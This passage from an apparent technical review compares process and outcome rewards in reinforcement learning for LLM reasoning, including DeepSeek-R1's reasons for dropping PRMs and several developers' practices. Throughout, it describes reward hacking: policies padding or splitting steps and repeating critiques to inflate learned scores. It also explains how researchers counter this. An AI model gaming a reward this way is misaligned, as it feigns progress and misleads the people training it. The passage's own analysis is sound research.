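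Outcome training may teach new reasoning or just make existing successes more frequent. Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts has the right answer, can help test which. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 90.0% with 64. A base model can also do well with many attempts. If it succeeds 5% of the time on a problem, it has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If the base model's pass@K matches the trained model's when K is large, training may only have made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce.

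But pass@K also counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. CoT-Pass@K requires at least one of the K attempts to have both the right answer and correct reasoning. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer to a problem in 4% of its attempts, but with sound reasoning in only 1%. Its expected pass@64 is 93%, while its CoT-Pass@64 is 47%. If training raised the share of sound, correct attempts to 50%, both measures would be close to 100%, so pass@64 would rise by only about 7 percentage points, while CoT-Pass@64 would rise by about 53.

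CoT-Pass@K requires a person or a model to judge the reasoning, and the judge's mistakes matter more as K grows. Suppose a base model never reasons soundly about a problem, but gets the right answer by luck in 3% of its attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of those. With 256 attempts, the judge has a 54% chance of accepting at least one unsound solution.

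## Step scores as a reward in reinforcement learning

A PRM can rank a policy's attempts even when all of them fail, which a check of the final answer can't do. But when its scores are used as the reward, training also reinforces steps that the PRM scores too highly. How much harm this does depends largely on how the training algorithm turns step scores into credit for individual tokens.

### Process supervision in GRPO

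*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO about a year before DeepSeek-R1, also describes a version with step rewards. The policy writes a group of solutions to one problem, and a PRM scores every step in all of them. If R is the set of all these scores, the algorithm replaces each score r with

r̃ = (r − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

A token's advantage is the sum of these normalized scores for its own step and every later step in the same solution.

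Suppose the policy attempts the baker problem twice, once correctly and once with the wrong division in step 3. The eight scores below have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns 0.9 into +0.58 and 0.1 into −1.73.

| Step | Score, correct attempt | Advantage | Score, failed attempt | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
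| 1 | 0.9 | +2.31 | 0.9 | −2.31 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +1.73 | 0.9 | −2.89 |
| 3 (division) | 0.9 | +1.15 | 0.1 | −3.46 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +0.58 | 0.1 | −1.73 |

With outcome rewards, every token in the correct attempt would have an advantage of +1 and every token in the failed one −1. With step scores, the wrong division gets the largest penalty. The two correct lines before it also lose credit, because their sums include the scores of the bad steps that follow.

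Shao and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Process supervision did better on both benchmarks, although they show the results only as curves. Both versions took their rewards from trained reward models, as in the Math-Shepherd experiments, so the comparison doesn't show whether step scores beat a direct answer check. The closest comparison is with a method that used the answer check to select the policy's correct solutions and trained on those. It did worse than GRPO, but that could be because it never penalized wrong solutions.

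The same paper warns that these algorithms treat the reward as fully reliable. It says that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, even though trained annotators produced them.

### Why adding up scores rewards padding

Suppose one solution has six steps that each score 0.9 and another has 20.

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps at 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
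| 20 steps at 0.9 | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the policy can more than triple it by writing 14 extra steps. These steps can be true but redundant, such as restatements of the problem or repeats of an earlier line, and PRMs trained to judge correctness are poor at penalizing redundancy.

Normalizing the scores as in *DeepSeekMath* doesn't solve this. If the group contains the two solutions above and a failed attempt with six steps at 0.1, each score of 0.9 becomes +0.48. The opening tokens have an advantage of 2.9 in the short solution and 9.6 in the long one, the same ratio as before. Steps that score below the group's average get negative rewards, which reverses the incentive, and a policy can reduce the total penalty for a failing solution by stopping early.

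*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that policies did exploit PRMs in this way, by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Adding a learned reward to the answer check sometimes produced a worse model than the answer check alone. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the PURE method, attributes the problem mainly to summing step scores and reports that training on summed scores collapsed early.

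Training can succeed even when step scores are summed. Math-Shepherd's PPO training also gave a reward at each step, and it improved Mistral-7B. A short run may end before the policy learns to exploit the sum, and a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model can delay this.

### Overoptimization and the cost of a fresh scorer

Overoptimization occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its output stalls or declines. The risk grows as training moves that output away from the kind of text the reward model learned from.

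The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but it can't offset a reward that grows without limit. If the reference model writes a certain type of answer once in 1,000 attempts, making that type nearly certain increases the KL divergence, the standard measure of drift, by about ln 1,000, or 6.9. With a penalty weight of 0.05, this reduces the reward by about 0.35. That is enough to discourage a complete switch to an answer that the scorer overrates by 0.3, but the 14 padded steps add 12.6.

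*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related exploit in training generative reward models, which compare two answers, write a critique and name the better answer. Since there are only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by luck. The researchers therefore added a process reward for critiques that make the same main points as a human's.

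The process reward first measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made, and the model learned to write too many critiques. F1 replaced recall and also penalized points that the human didn't make, but late in long training runs the model started repeating identical critiques. Its responses became far too long, and the process reward kept rising while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The fix was to tell the language model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first, though a different exploit would need its own instruction.

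A more general remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest output. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with its 7-billion-parameter model. After a round of training, the researchers used the current policy to generate new data for the reward model, mixed in 10% of older data, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. Two rounds improved the results significantly, with most of the gain in the first.

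Wang and colleagues trained a second network to predict the critique reward for examples that had no human critique. The network stayed accurate when they updated it at every training step, but its accuracy fell steadily over training when they froze it. The table gives the time per training step when the added work runs after the policy has finished generating and when it runs partly in parallel.

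| Policy size | Outcome reward only | Updated scorer, in sequence | Updated scorer, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 156 s | 289 s | 196 s |
| 32 billion | 655 s | 874 s | 766 s |

In parallel, the extra time is 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one. The scorer starts from the same model as the policy, so training it also uses up much of the memory that GRPO saves by dropping PPO's value model.

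For a mathematics PRM, producing the labels could take more compute than updating the model. At the rate Yang and colleagues reported for sampled continuations, relabelling 1,000 solutions of 20 steps each would take about 460 hours on an A100 chip, and the policy would soon change again. Some newer methods, such as PRIME, avoid step labels by using checks of the final answer to update the PRM.

### Limiting what a solution can earn

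Other fixes leave the PRM unchanged but alter how its scores are converted into rewards, so that extra steps can't raise the total reward without limit. Gao and colleagues propose two such fixes, clipping and differencing.

A simple form of clipping replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. If η is 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.1 loses 0.7. The solutions with six and 20 good steps now both earn zero. Padding no longer pays, but each further step can only lose reward, which gives the policy a reason to leave out steps that the PRM might misjudge.

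Differencing rewards the change from one score to the next, rₜ − rₜ₋₁. The intermediate scores cancel, so the changes add up to the last score minus the first. Extra steps that all score 0.9 therefore earn nothing. In the failed baker solution, where the scores were 0.98, 0.97, 0.04 and 0.03, the changes are −0.01, −0.93 and −0.01, so nearly all of the penalty falls on the wrong division. However, the total now depends heavily on the final step, so a policy that can make its last line look convincing gets most of the reward, much as it would from an ORM.

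Cheng and colleagues replace the sum of later scores with the lowest of them. The difference is clearest when a solution makes a mistake in step 3 and then recovers.

| Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores | Lowest of this and later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sum gives the wrong step twice as much credit as the correct last step because more steps follow it. An algorithm could correct for this by subtracting the expected credit at each position, but that requires a value model or something similar. The minimum needs no correction to give the wrong step the lowest credit, but it gives the two good steps before it the same credit.

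The minimum also can't exceed the best single score, no matter how long the solution is. But it falls if the PRM wrongly gives even one correct step a low score, and this mistake is more likely in long solutions. The minimum therefore favours short solutions, as clipping does.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, change what the score measures. A step earns the change it makes in the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. They estimate that chance with a prover, a separate policy that tries to finish the solution from each point. If V^μ(s) is the prover's chance of success from the partial solution s, the reward for step t is

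V^μ(sₜ) − V^μ(sₜ₋₁).

If the completer from the Monte Carlo example is the prover, the wrong division in the baker problem gets a reward of −0.5, because it lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.25. A true but pointless restatement would barely change the chance of success, so its reward would be close to zero.

The prover has to differ from the policy because outcome training already favours steps that raise the policy's own chance of success. Rewarding those steps again would strengthen that signal without changing its direction. A different prover can separate steps from which the policy is currently about equally likely to succeed. For example, on a problem that the policy almost never solves, it usually fails after either a good or a bad opening, but a slightly better prover might succeed from the good one.

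A much stronger prover may not help, because it repairs nearly every mistake and so almost removes the penalty for making one. A prover that always fails gives every step a score of zero. The prover therefore has to be able to finish the solution from some points and not others, and the best choice of prover will change as the policy improves.

Setlur and colleagues claim a large gain in sample efficiency over outcome supervision. Their method still depends on a trained network to predict the prover's success, because sampling continuations at every step during training would be very slow. A policy can exploit that network's errors too.

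### Using the PRM only to find the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points to a mismatch between how researchers test PRMs and how they use them. Benchmarks such as ProcessBench test whether a PRM can find the first wrong step. Most training methods instead use its raw scores as rewards, although nobody can say what the correct score for a step would be. The paper's method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses the PRM only to find the first error, and only in solutions with a wrong final answer.

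Of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the error came about a third of the way through. The researchers also had a model attempt 30 problems from the AIME 2025 competition 32 times each. They then took the correct opening of every failed attempt and sampled 32 continuations from it. For eight problems that the model had failed all 32 times, at least one continuation succeeded. This may be partly due to the larger number of attempts, which could reach 1,024 per problem. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 94% chance of failing 32 times in a row, but an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts.

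VPPO first gives each token a value:

- 1 if the final answer is right
- α if the answer is wrong and the token comes before the first error
- 0 if the answer is wrong and the token comes later

In the experiments, α was 0.5. The method averages these values over each solution, takes the mean of those averages across the group, and subtracts that mean from every token's value. Suppose one of four attempts at the baker problem succeeds and the other three go wrong halfway through. The solution averages are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.44. Tokens in the successful attempt get an advantage of +0.56, those in the correct first half of each failed attempt get +0.06, and those in the second half get −0.44.

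If all four attempts fail halfway, the openings get +0.25 and the rest −0.25. A model trained with ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from the group. When most attempts succeed, the group mean exceeds 0.5 and the correct openings would get a penalty. For models that already write good openings, the paper recommends raising those negative values to zero.

The design limits the damage a bad PRM can do. The PRM scores only solutions with wrong answers, so it can't lower the reward for a right answer, and a wrong answer can get at most half that reward. But a right answer reached by bad reasoning still gets the full reward, and penalizing such reasoning was one of the original reasons for step scores.

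The policy still learned to exploit the reward by dividing its solutions into substantially more steps. The researchers had asked it to label its reasoning "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and their software split the text at these labels. A long step that ends in an error earns no reward, but if the policy divides the same text into five short steps and only the last is wrong, the first four are rewarded. The researchers reduced this effect by withholding the reward from the end of each correct opening, over as many tokens as the problem statement contained. This cut worked best in their tests, but they acknowledge that it may not suit other settings and that the method still depends on the step labels.

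They used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM and treated the first step scoring below 0.8 as the first error, a threshold they chose on ProcessBench. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. All the training methods use the answer check. "Averaged scores" mixes the answer check with the mean PRM score, and "Share correct" gives a wrong solution partial credit based on the proportion of its steps before the first error.

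| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Averaged scores | Share correct | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

All three models performed worse with averaged PRM scores added than they did under GRPO with the answer check alone. Averaging removes the reward for length, so padding can't be the only problem with raw scores. Both of the older methods also reduce a solution to a single number, so the correct early steps of a failed solution get the same advantage as the error.

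VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points and added about 10% to the time for each training step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, much of the gain comes from one competition, HMMT February 2025, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. Without that competition, the average gain is about half a point. The results with many attempts are stronger. Given 128 attempts at each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025, the same model solved 59.9% of them at least once with VPPO and 53.3% with GRPO. That fits the idea that rewarding good openings preserves approaches that outcome training would discard.

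Liu and colleagues also prove bounds on the number of samples needed in an idealized problem, a tree H reasoning steps deep in which correct paths are rare. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, learning from outcome rewards takes at least 2ᴴ/H samples on average, while learning from their reward takes at most H. For 20 steps, these bounds are about 52,000 and 20 samples. A real PRM often misplaces the first error, so the advantage in practice will be much smaller, as the table suggests.

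Wang and colleagues made the opposite choice about failures and gave their critique reward only when the verdict was right. Wrong verdicts nearly always came with bad critiques, so few good critiques lost the reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% over seven benchmark scores with this rule, 62.8% when wrong verdicts could also earn the critique reward, and 61.6% with no critique reward. (The paper gives an overall figure of 64.8% for the first of these, but that doesn't match its individual scores.) When the researchers used the critique reward only on the half of the data that had human critiques, the model did worse than with outcome rewards on all of the data.

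### Two tests on very small models

Exact step checks avoid one problem, since the policy has no neural scorer to exploit. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The table shows accuracy on the 1,319 test problems for different mixtures of this reward and the answer check.

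| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 |

The ten-point gap between the two pure rewards is large, but each figure comes from a single training run. The dip at a weight of 0.1 may just be variation between runs. The process reward draws on complete worked solutions, while the outcome reward uses only the final number, so part of the gap may come from the extra information.

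According to the paper's abstract, process-only training produces more valid reasoning and more appropriate length, but the paper's measurements on 45 questions show the reverse. In an error analysis assisted by GPT-4o, the reasoning was valid in 22% of the process-only model's solutions, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model. The process-only solutions also differed most from the reference length, by 6.5 steps on average compared with 3.6, and a smaller share of their steps earned the process reward, 64% compared with 77%. The mixture with a weight of 0.9 on process had the highest share of solutions with valid reasoning, at 60%. The model trained only on step matches got the most answers right, but its solutions were long and often inconsistent despite the length penalty.

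Step rewards can also fail to improve a model. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models of 0.6, 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on long algebra and logic problems, about half of which had no valid answer. They split the reasoning into steps at sentences, line breaks or explicit step tags. They scored the steps using a language-model judge, matches with intermediate values or the model's own uncertainty, and rewarded the reasoning and the answer either separately or together. They report that none of these designs helped any of the three models on either task, but they give no figures.

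These tasks were also hard for outcome rewards. On the algebra problems, GRPO trained all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for exactly half of the questions. Adding one correct worked solution to every group of attempts instead raised accuracy to 61%, 99% and 66% for the three models in order of size.

Both studies compared intermediate values with known ones, but only the GSM8K study found a benefit. Before training, its 0.5-billion-parameter model could already answer a third of the GSM8K problems without writing any reasoning, whereas the models in the deduction study solved less than 1% of the answerable algebra problems. A step reward can only reinforce good steps that the policy already writes, and when the policy can solve almost none of the problems, it may write too few good steps for the scores to help.

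## What DeepSeek and other developers reported

The belief that AI developers gave up on PRMs rests largely on one paragraph in DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1. The report reached a wide audience, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says that by that September people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Other developers have described their use of step scores only briefly, and several of the largest have disclosed almost nothing.

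### DeepSeek's three objections

DeepSeek begins by calling PRMs a reasonable way to guide a model towards better approaches. It then lists three limitations that "may hinder" their ultimate success:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling is hard to scale up.
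- A model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training process.

The first two objections fit the difficulties that other researchers had with backtracking and with automatic labels.

The word "inevitably" is stronger than DeepSeek's evidence supports. DeepSeek cites only a 2022 study for the claim, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimized language models against learned reward models. As optimization continued, answer quality rose and then fell. Their reward models scored whole answers, so the study supports a general worry about learned reward models but didn't test step scores.

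DeepSeek was also more cautious elsewhere in the January version of *DeepSeek-R1*, where it said it had used no neural reward model for R1-Zero because such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. In a later revision, it called neural reward models "susceptible" to hacking. Both statements apply to outcome reward models as much as to PRMs, so they are a reason to prefer fixed rules to learned scorers.

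DeepSeek concludes that PRMs are good at reranking a model's best answers and can assist a guided search. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, it found their advantages "limited compared to the additional computational overhead". DeepSeek was weighing the benefit against the extra computation, so the PRM may still have improved the policy a little. Reward hacking probably did not ruin every run, because the overhead would then hardly have mattered.

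The size of the R1-Zero run shows why the computation required by a PRM was a concern. DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. Each could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536. A PRM would have had to read all of them, while checking a final answer takes very little computation. To be worth using, the PRM would have had to improve training more than extra attempts using the same computation.

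DeepSeek also warns readers against generalizing. It writes that its failures do "not imply that these approaches are incapable of developing effective reasoning models".

### An experiment without details

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the report on 17 September 2025. Its long supplement adds many technical details, but the paragraph on PRMs is essentially unchanged. Neither version gives the PRM's size, its training data or the source of its labels, which could have been people, sampled continuations or a language-model judge. DeepSeek also doesn't explain how it divided solutions into steps or turned the step scores into rewards, and it provides no table comparing training with and without the PRM.

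These details could change how one interprets the failure. *DeepSeekMath* had reported a benefit from step rewards a year earlier, but its method sums step scores, which a policy can exploit by adding unnecessary steps. If the R1 team used the same method, summing may have caused some of the reward hacking, and using the lowest step score instead might have reduced it. If the labels were poor, better ones might have helped. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell which explanation is right.

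DeepSeek published enough detail about its helpfulness reward model for another laboratory to try to reproduce it, but not enough about its PRM. The helpfulness model scores how useful a response is, and DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in average score. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. The report also gives the batch size and learning rate.

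DeepSeek dates the PRM's failure to "the early stages" of developing R1. Training on outcome rewards also failed in the project's initial phase, because DeepSeek was using smaller models. DeepSeek doesn't say which models it used to test the PRM. If it used those smaller ones, the result might reflect their weakness more than any fault in step rewards.

### The failed tree search

DeepSeek describes a second unsuccessful attempt, which used Monte Carlo tree search. DeepSeek prompted the policy to tag its reasoning steps so that the search could extend a solution one step at a time. A pretrained value model guided the search for answers. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

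DeepSeek hoped the policy and value models would improve each other, as in DeepMind's AlphaGo. But a language model can continue a text in far more ways than a player can continue a game of Go. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, and found that the policy could then get stuck on solutions that were only locally best. It also struggled to train a value model to judge fine-grained steps. Since that model guided every step, its mistakes directly affected the solutions used for training.

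Like a PRM, a value model scores unfinished reasoning. DeepSeek had trouble with both, which makes its account of the PRM somewhat more credible, although it gives no figures for the tree search either. It concluded, much as it had for the PRM, that tree search with a pre-trained value model can improve answers at test time, but that using it to improve the policy repeatedly remains difficult.

### The reward models DeepSeek kept

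DeepSeek still used learned reward models for some tasks. The last stage of reinforcement learning for R1 lasted 1,700 steps and included general requests whose answers no program could check. For these, DeepSeek used the helpfulness model and a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model assessed the whole response, including the reasoning, but gave it a single score, so it wasn't a PRM.

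DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the final 400 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It documents this in the supplement, but the case involves a preference reward, not a PRM. DeepSeek doesn't say whether it also tried limiting how long it trained on step scores.

R1's rewards also covered more than the final answer. R1-Zero had often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

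reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

DeepSeek rewarded the model for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, so a chain with 900 English words out of 1,000 would get 0.9 if English were the target. The reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read. It applies to the reasoning text but doesn't measure whether any step is correct, and because it is a simple count, there is no neural scorer for the policy to exploit.

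In the supplement, DeepSeek recommends two kinds of reward as robust against hacking: fixed rules, and a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. It reports that the language model works best for short, well-defined answers, such as a phrase or a sentence, and generalizes poorly to long or open-ended writing. A judge with a reference answer has a much easier task than a PRM, which usually has to assess a step without one.

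### How later papers described R1

Later papers have described DeepSeek's decision in very different ways. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects develop, lists the three objections as the reasons DeepSeek dropped PRMs. This fairly summarizes what happened in the R1 project but not DeepSeek's general view of PRMs, because DeepSeek still considered them useful for reranking and search.

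*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) misdescribes how DeepSeek trained R1. It says R1 used a stepwise reward model and human-annotated reasoning with a correctness label for each step, but DeepSeek states that it used neither a process nor an outcome neural reward model for reasoning tasks. Readers who relied on the survey would think R1 was a success for PRMs.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, places reinforcement learning with process rewards under "Other Techniques". It lists several examples, so some researchers kept working on the method in the months after R1. But people trying to reproduce R1 had good reason to start with outcome rewards, because R1 used them, so how often they did is weak evidence of how the two methods compare.

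### Meta, Moonshot AI and Qwen

In July 2024, six months before R1, Meta reported using PRMs to train its Llama 3 models. It used these stepwise reward models to filter out training solutions with incorrect reasoning and, for harder problems, in a Monte Carlo tree search to find valid solutions. Meta then trained the policy to imitate the solutions that remained.

Filtering training data with a PRM carries less risk than using its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A filter can keep a bad solution, but the policy doesn't receive the PRM's score, so it can't repeatedly adjust its output to raise it. Repeated rounds of filtering would bring back some of the risk, because each new policy would learn from solutions that the PRM had overrated. Meta's report is evidence that a major developer found step scores useful for preparing data, which doesn't contradict DeepSeek's finding about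 rewards.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its Kimi k1.5 report in the same month as DeepSeek's R1 report. It presents doing without PRMs, value models and tree search as an advantage because this keeps the training method simple. Moonshot also gives a reason for avoiding value models that applies to many step scores. Suppose the policy writes "18 ÷ 6 = 4" in the baker problem, then notices the mistake and reaches the correct answer of $15. An accurate value model would penalize the wrong division because it lowered the chance of success. Moonshot wanted the model to learn from attempts like this, and a final-answer reward credits the whole attempt, including the mistake and its correction.

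Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, sees the same property as a weakness. He told *Science News* that R1-Zero's training rewarded every token in a successful attempt, even those in tangents and dead ends. In his view, a model trained this way hasn't necessarily learned anything about the process of reasoning.

Moonshot and Kambhampati are both partly right. A detour that often makes the policy fail will lose credit over many attempts, so outcome training doesn't reward every mistake. But a detour that only wastes time loses no reward unless the developer penalizes length. Moonshot's argument is also weaker against a step score that recognizes corrections, because that score could penalize the wrong division and reward the repair. Neither Moonshot nor Kambhampati offers an experiment that compares these options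 on the same policy.

Alibaba's Qwen team released two PRMs in January 2025 that were among the best open ones, but it reported no reinforcement-learning runs with them. For the reasoning stage of Qwen3's training, which it described in May 2025, the team instead used outcome checks, with 3,995 problems each paired with a way to verify the answer.

Moonshot similarly trained Kimi K2 (July 2025) on tasks with checkable results, and for other tasks had the model compare its own responses against written criteria. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) on reasoning and agent tasks using rule-based outcome rewards, plus rewards for length and consistent language. A month earlier, however, DeepSeek had returned to scoring the reasoning itself in DeepSeekMath-V2, which uses a learned verifier to grade proofs. The method that worked for R1 wasn't available because a proof has no final number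 to check.

### Rewards for long agent tasks

An AI agent carries out a task through many actions, such as searching the web, running code or editing a file. Outcome rewards have two weaknesses for such tasks. First, the result may be hard to check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points this out for agent tasks with several acceptable results. Second, even a reliable check gives only one reward for the whole attempt. DeepSeek had a related problem with R1 and did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long.

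MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) describes how the Chinese company trained its M2.5 model on agent tasks with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens. A single result may depend on thousands of actions, so it gives very little information about any one of them. MiniMax therefore added what it calls a process reward, which responds to particular kinds of behaviour along the way, for example by penalising language mixing and certain errors in calling tools.

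*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report from May, gives the formula. The reward at step t is

rₜ = α × process reward + β × speed reward + performance reward,

where α and β set the weights of the first two parts. The speed reward is higher when the agent finishes faster than a reference time, which encourages it to run tools in parallel. For each step, the algorithm adds up the rewards from that step to the end and subtracts a baseline.

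Suppose an agent makes three tool calls and completes its task, earning a final performance reward of 1. The second call has a formatting error, for which the agent gets a weighted penalty of 0.2. This example leaves out speed.

| Tool call | Reward at this call | Sum from here to the end | Sum without the process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2. Formatting error | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
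| 3. Correct, task completed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With only an outcome reward, all three calls get equal credit. The process reward gives the faulty call less credit than the last one. But the first call, which was correct, loses as much credit as the faulty one because its sum includes the later penalty. The algorithm has to correct for this over many attempts, as it does with outcome rewards.

MiniMax's process reward differs from a PRM in what it measures. A program can recognize a malformed tool call from its format, without judging the reasoning. Zhipu AI's August 2025 report on GLM-4.5 describes a stricter rule of the same kind, under which a tool call in the wrong format ends the attempt with no reward. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward resembles MiniMax's penalty for mixing languages, except that DeepSeek added it to the reward for the whole response. What MiniMax calls a process reward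 may therefore be very close to something DeepSeek used after rejecting PRMs.

MiniMax's reward for "well-structured intermediate reasoning steps" could be closer to a PRM, but the May report doesn't explain how the system recognizes such steps. If a language model judges the structure, the policy could learn to write steps that look orderly but aren't useful. The policy could also earn more reward by writing more steps, because the algorithm adds up the rewards. The speed reward might discourage this, since extra steps take time.

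MiniMax claims that the process reward substantially improves credit assignment, but its description doesn't compare results with and without the reward. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, as is the size of DeepSeek's failure.

MiniMax still prefers exact outcome checks when it selects training data. For some spreadsheet tasks, for example, a program recalculates the formulas and compares the resulting cells with a reference workbook. The company also scores reasoning traces against quality criteria before including them, much as Meta filtered solutions for Llama 3. It doesn't say whether it scores each step or the trace as a whole.

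### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

In 2023, OpenAI published the best-known result in favour of PRMs, but it has disclosed little about the rewards used to train its reasoning models. When it introduced the first of them, o1, in September 2024, it said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. It didn't say whether the reward came from final answers, step scores or both.

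Many researchers guessed that o1 used a PRM, perhaps with tree search. They had some circumstantial evidence, since OpenAI's list of foundational contributors to o1 included Lightman, Kosaraju and Cobbe, who had all worked on its PRM study. But these three had also worked on outcome models, and their past work on PRMs doesn't show that o1 used one.

R1's results weakened the guess without refuting it. DeepSeek's tests put R1 close to the December 2024 version of o1:

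| Test | R1 (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 75.7 |

These scores show that a developer can reach roughly this level without a PRM. OpenAI could still have reached it another way, since different training methods can produce similar scores.

Google has published more research on PRMs. Its researchers developed OmegaPRM and used it to improve Gemini Pro's answers through weighted voting. That experiment tested a way to select answers and doesn't show how Google trains the Gemini models it sells. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google mentions verifiable rewards and rewards from generative models. Those generative models could include one that judges individual steps, but Google doesn't give enough detail to tell.

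Anthropic has also confirmed that it trains its Claude models with reinforcement learning, but it hasn't published a full description of the rewards. In February 2025, it said it hadn't applied its usual character training to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking. This doesn't show whether Anthropic scored reasoning steps for correctness.

A company's silence about PRMs isn't evidence that they worked or that they failed. Companies have a commercial reason to keep a valuable use of PRMs secret and little reason to publish a failure. DeepSeek's account is unusual because companies seldom describe what didn't work.

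### How far developers abandoned PRMs

The table shows the clearest public statements, including two about process rewards that don't require a PRM.

| Developer and model | Use | Adopted or dropped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (July 2024) | Filtering training data and guiding search | Adopted | To remove solutions with incorrect reasoning |
| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | Reward in reinforcement learning | Tried, then dropped | Hard to define and label steps; reward hacking; cost |
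| Moonshot AI, Kimi k1.5 (January 2025) | Reward in reinforcement learning | Not adopted | A simpler method was effective |
| Alibaba, Qwen PRMs (January 2025) | Choosing answers and finding errors | Developed and released | To identify errors in mathematical reasoning |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4.5 (August 2025) | Rule against malformed tool calls | Adopted, without a PRM | To make agents use the correct format |
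| MiniMax, M2.5 (February 2026) | Rewards for behaviour during agent tasks | Adopted; no PRM described | Credit assignment over very long contexts |

Only DeepSeek reports trying a PRM as a training reward for a flagship reasoning model and then dropping it. "Abandonment" describes that decision accurately but overstates the change across the industry, because none of these developers had previously reported training a large flagship model mainly on step scores. The reports from 2025 show that several developers chose outcome rewards for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check.

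They still saw some other uses for step scores. DeepSeek's objections hardly apply to Meta's filter or Qwen's error-finding models, and DeepSeek itself considered PRMs good at reranking. MiniMax has gone back to rewarding agents partway through a task, though mostly for behaviour that seems easier to check than the correctness of an argument.

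## Newer forms of step-level feedback

Several newer methods address some of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs by getting feedback on the reasoning from other sources, such as a check of the final answer, a program or a stronger model.

### Token rewards from an outcome model

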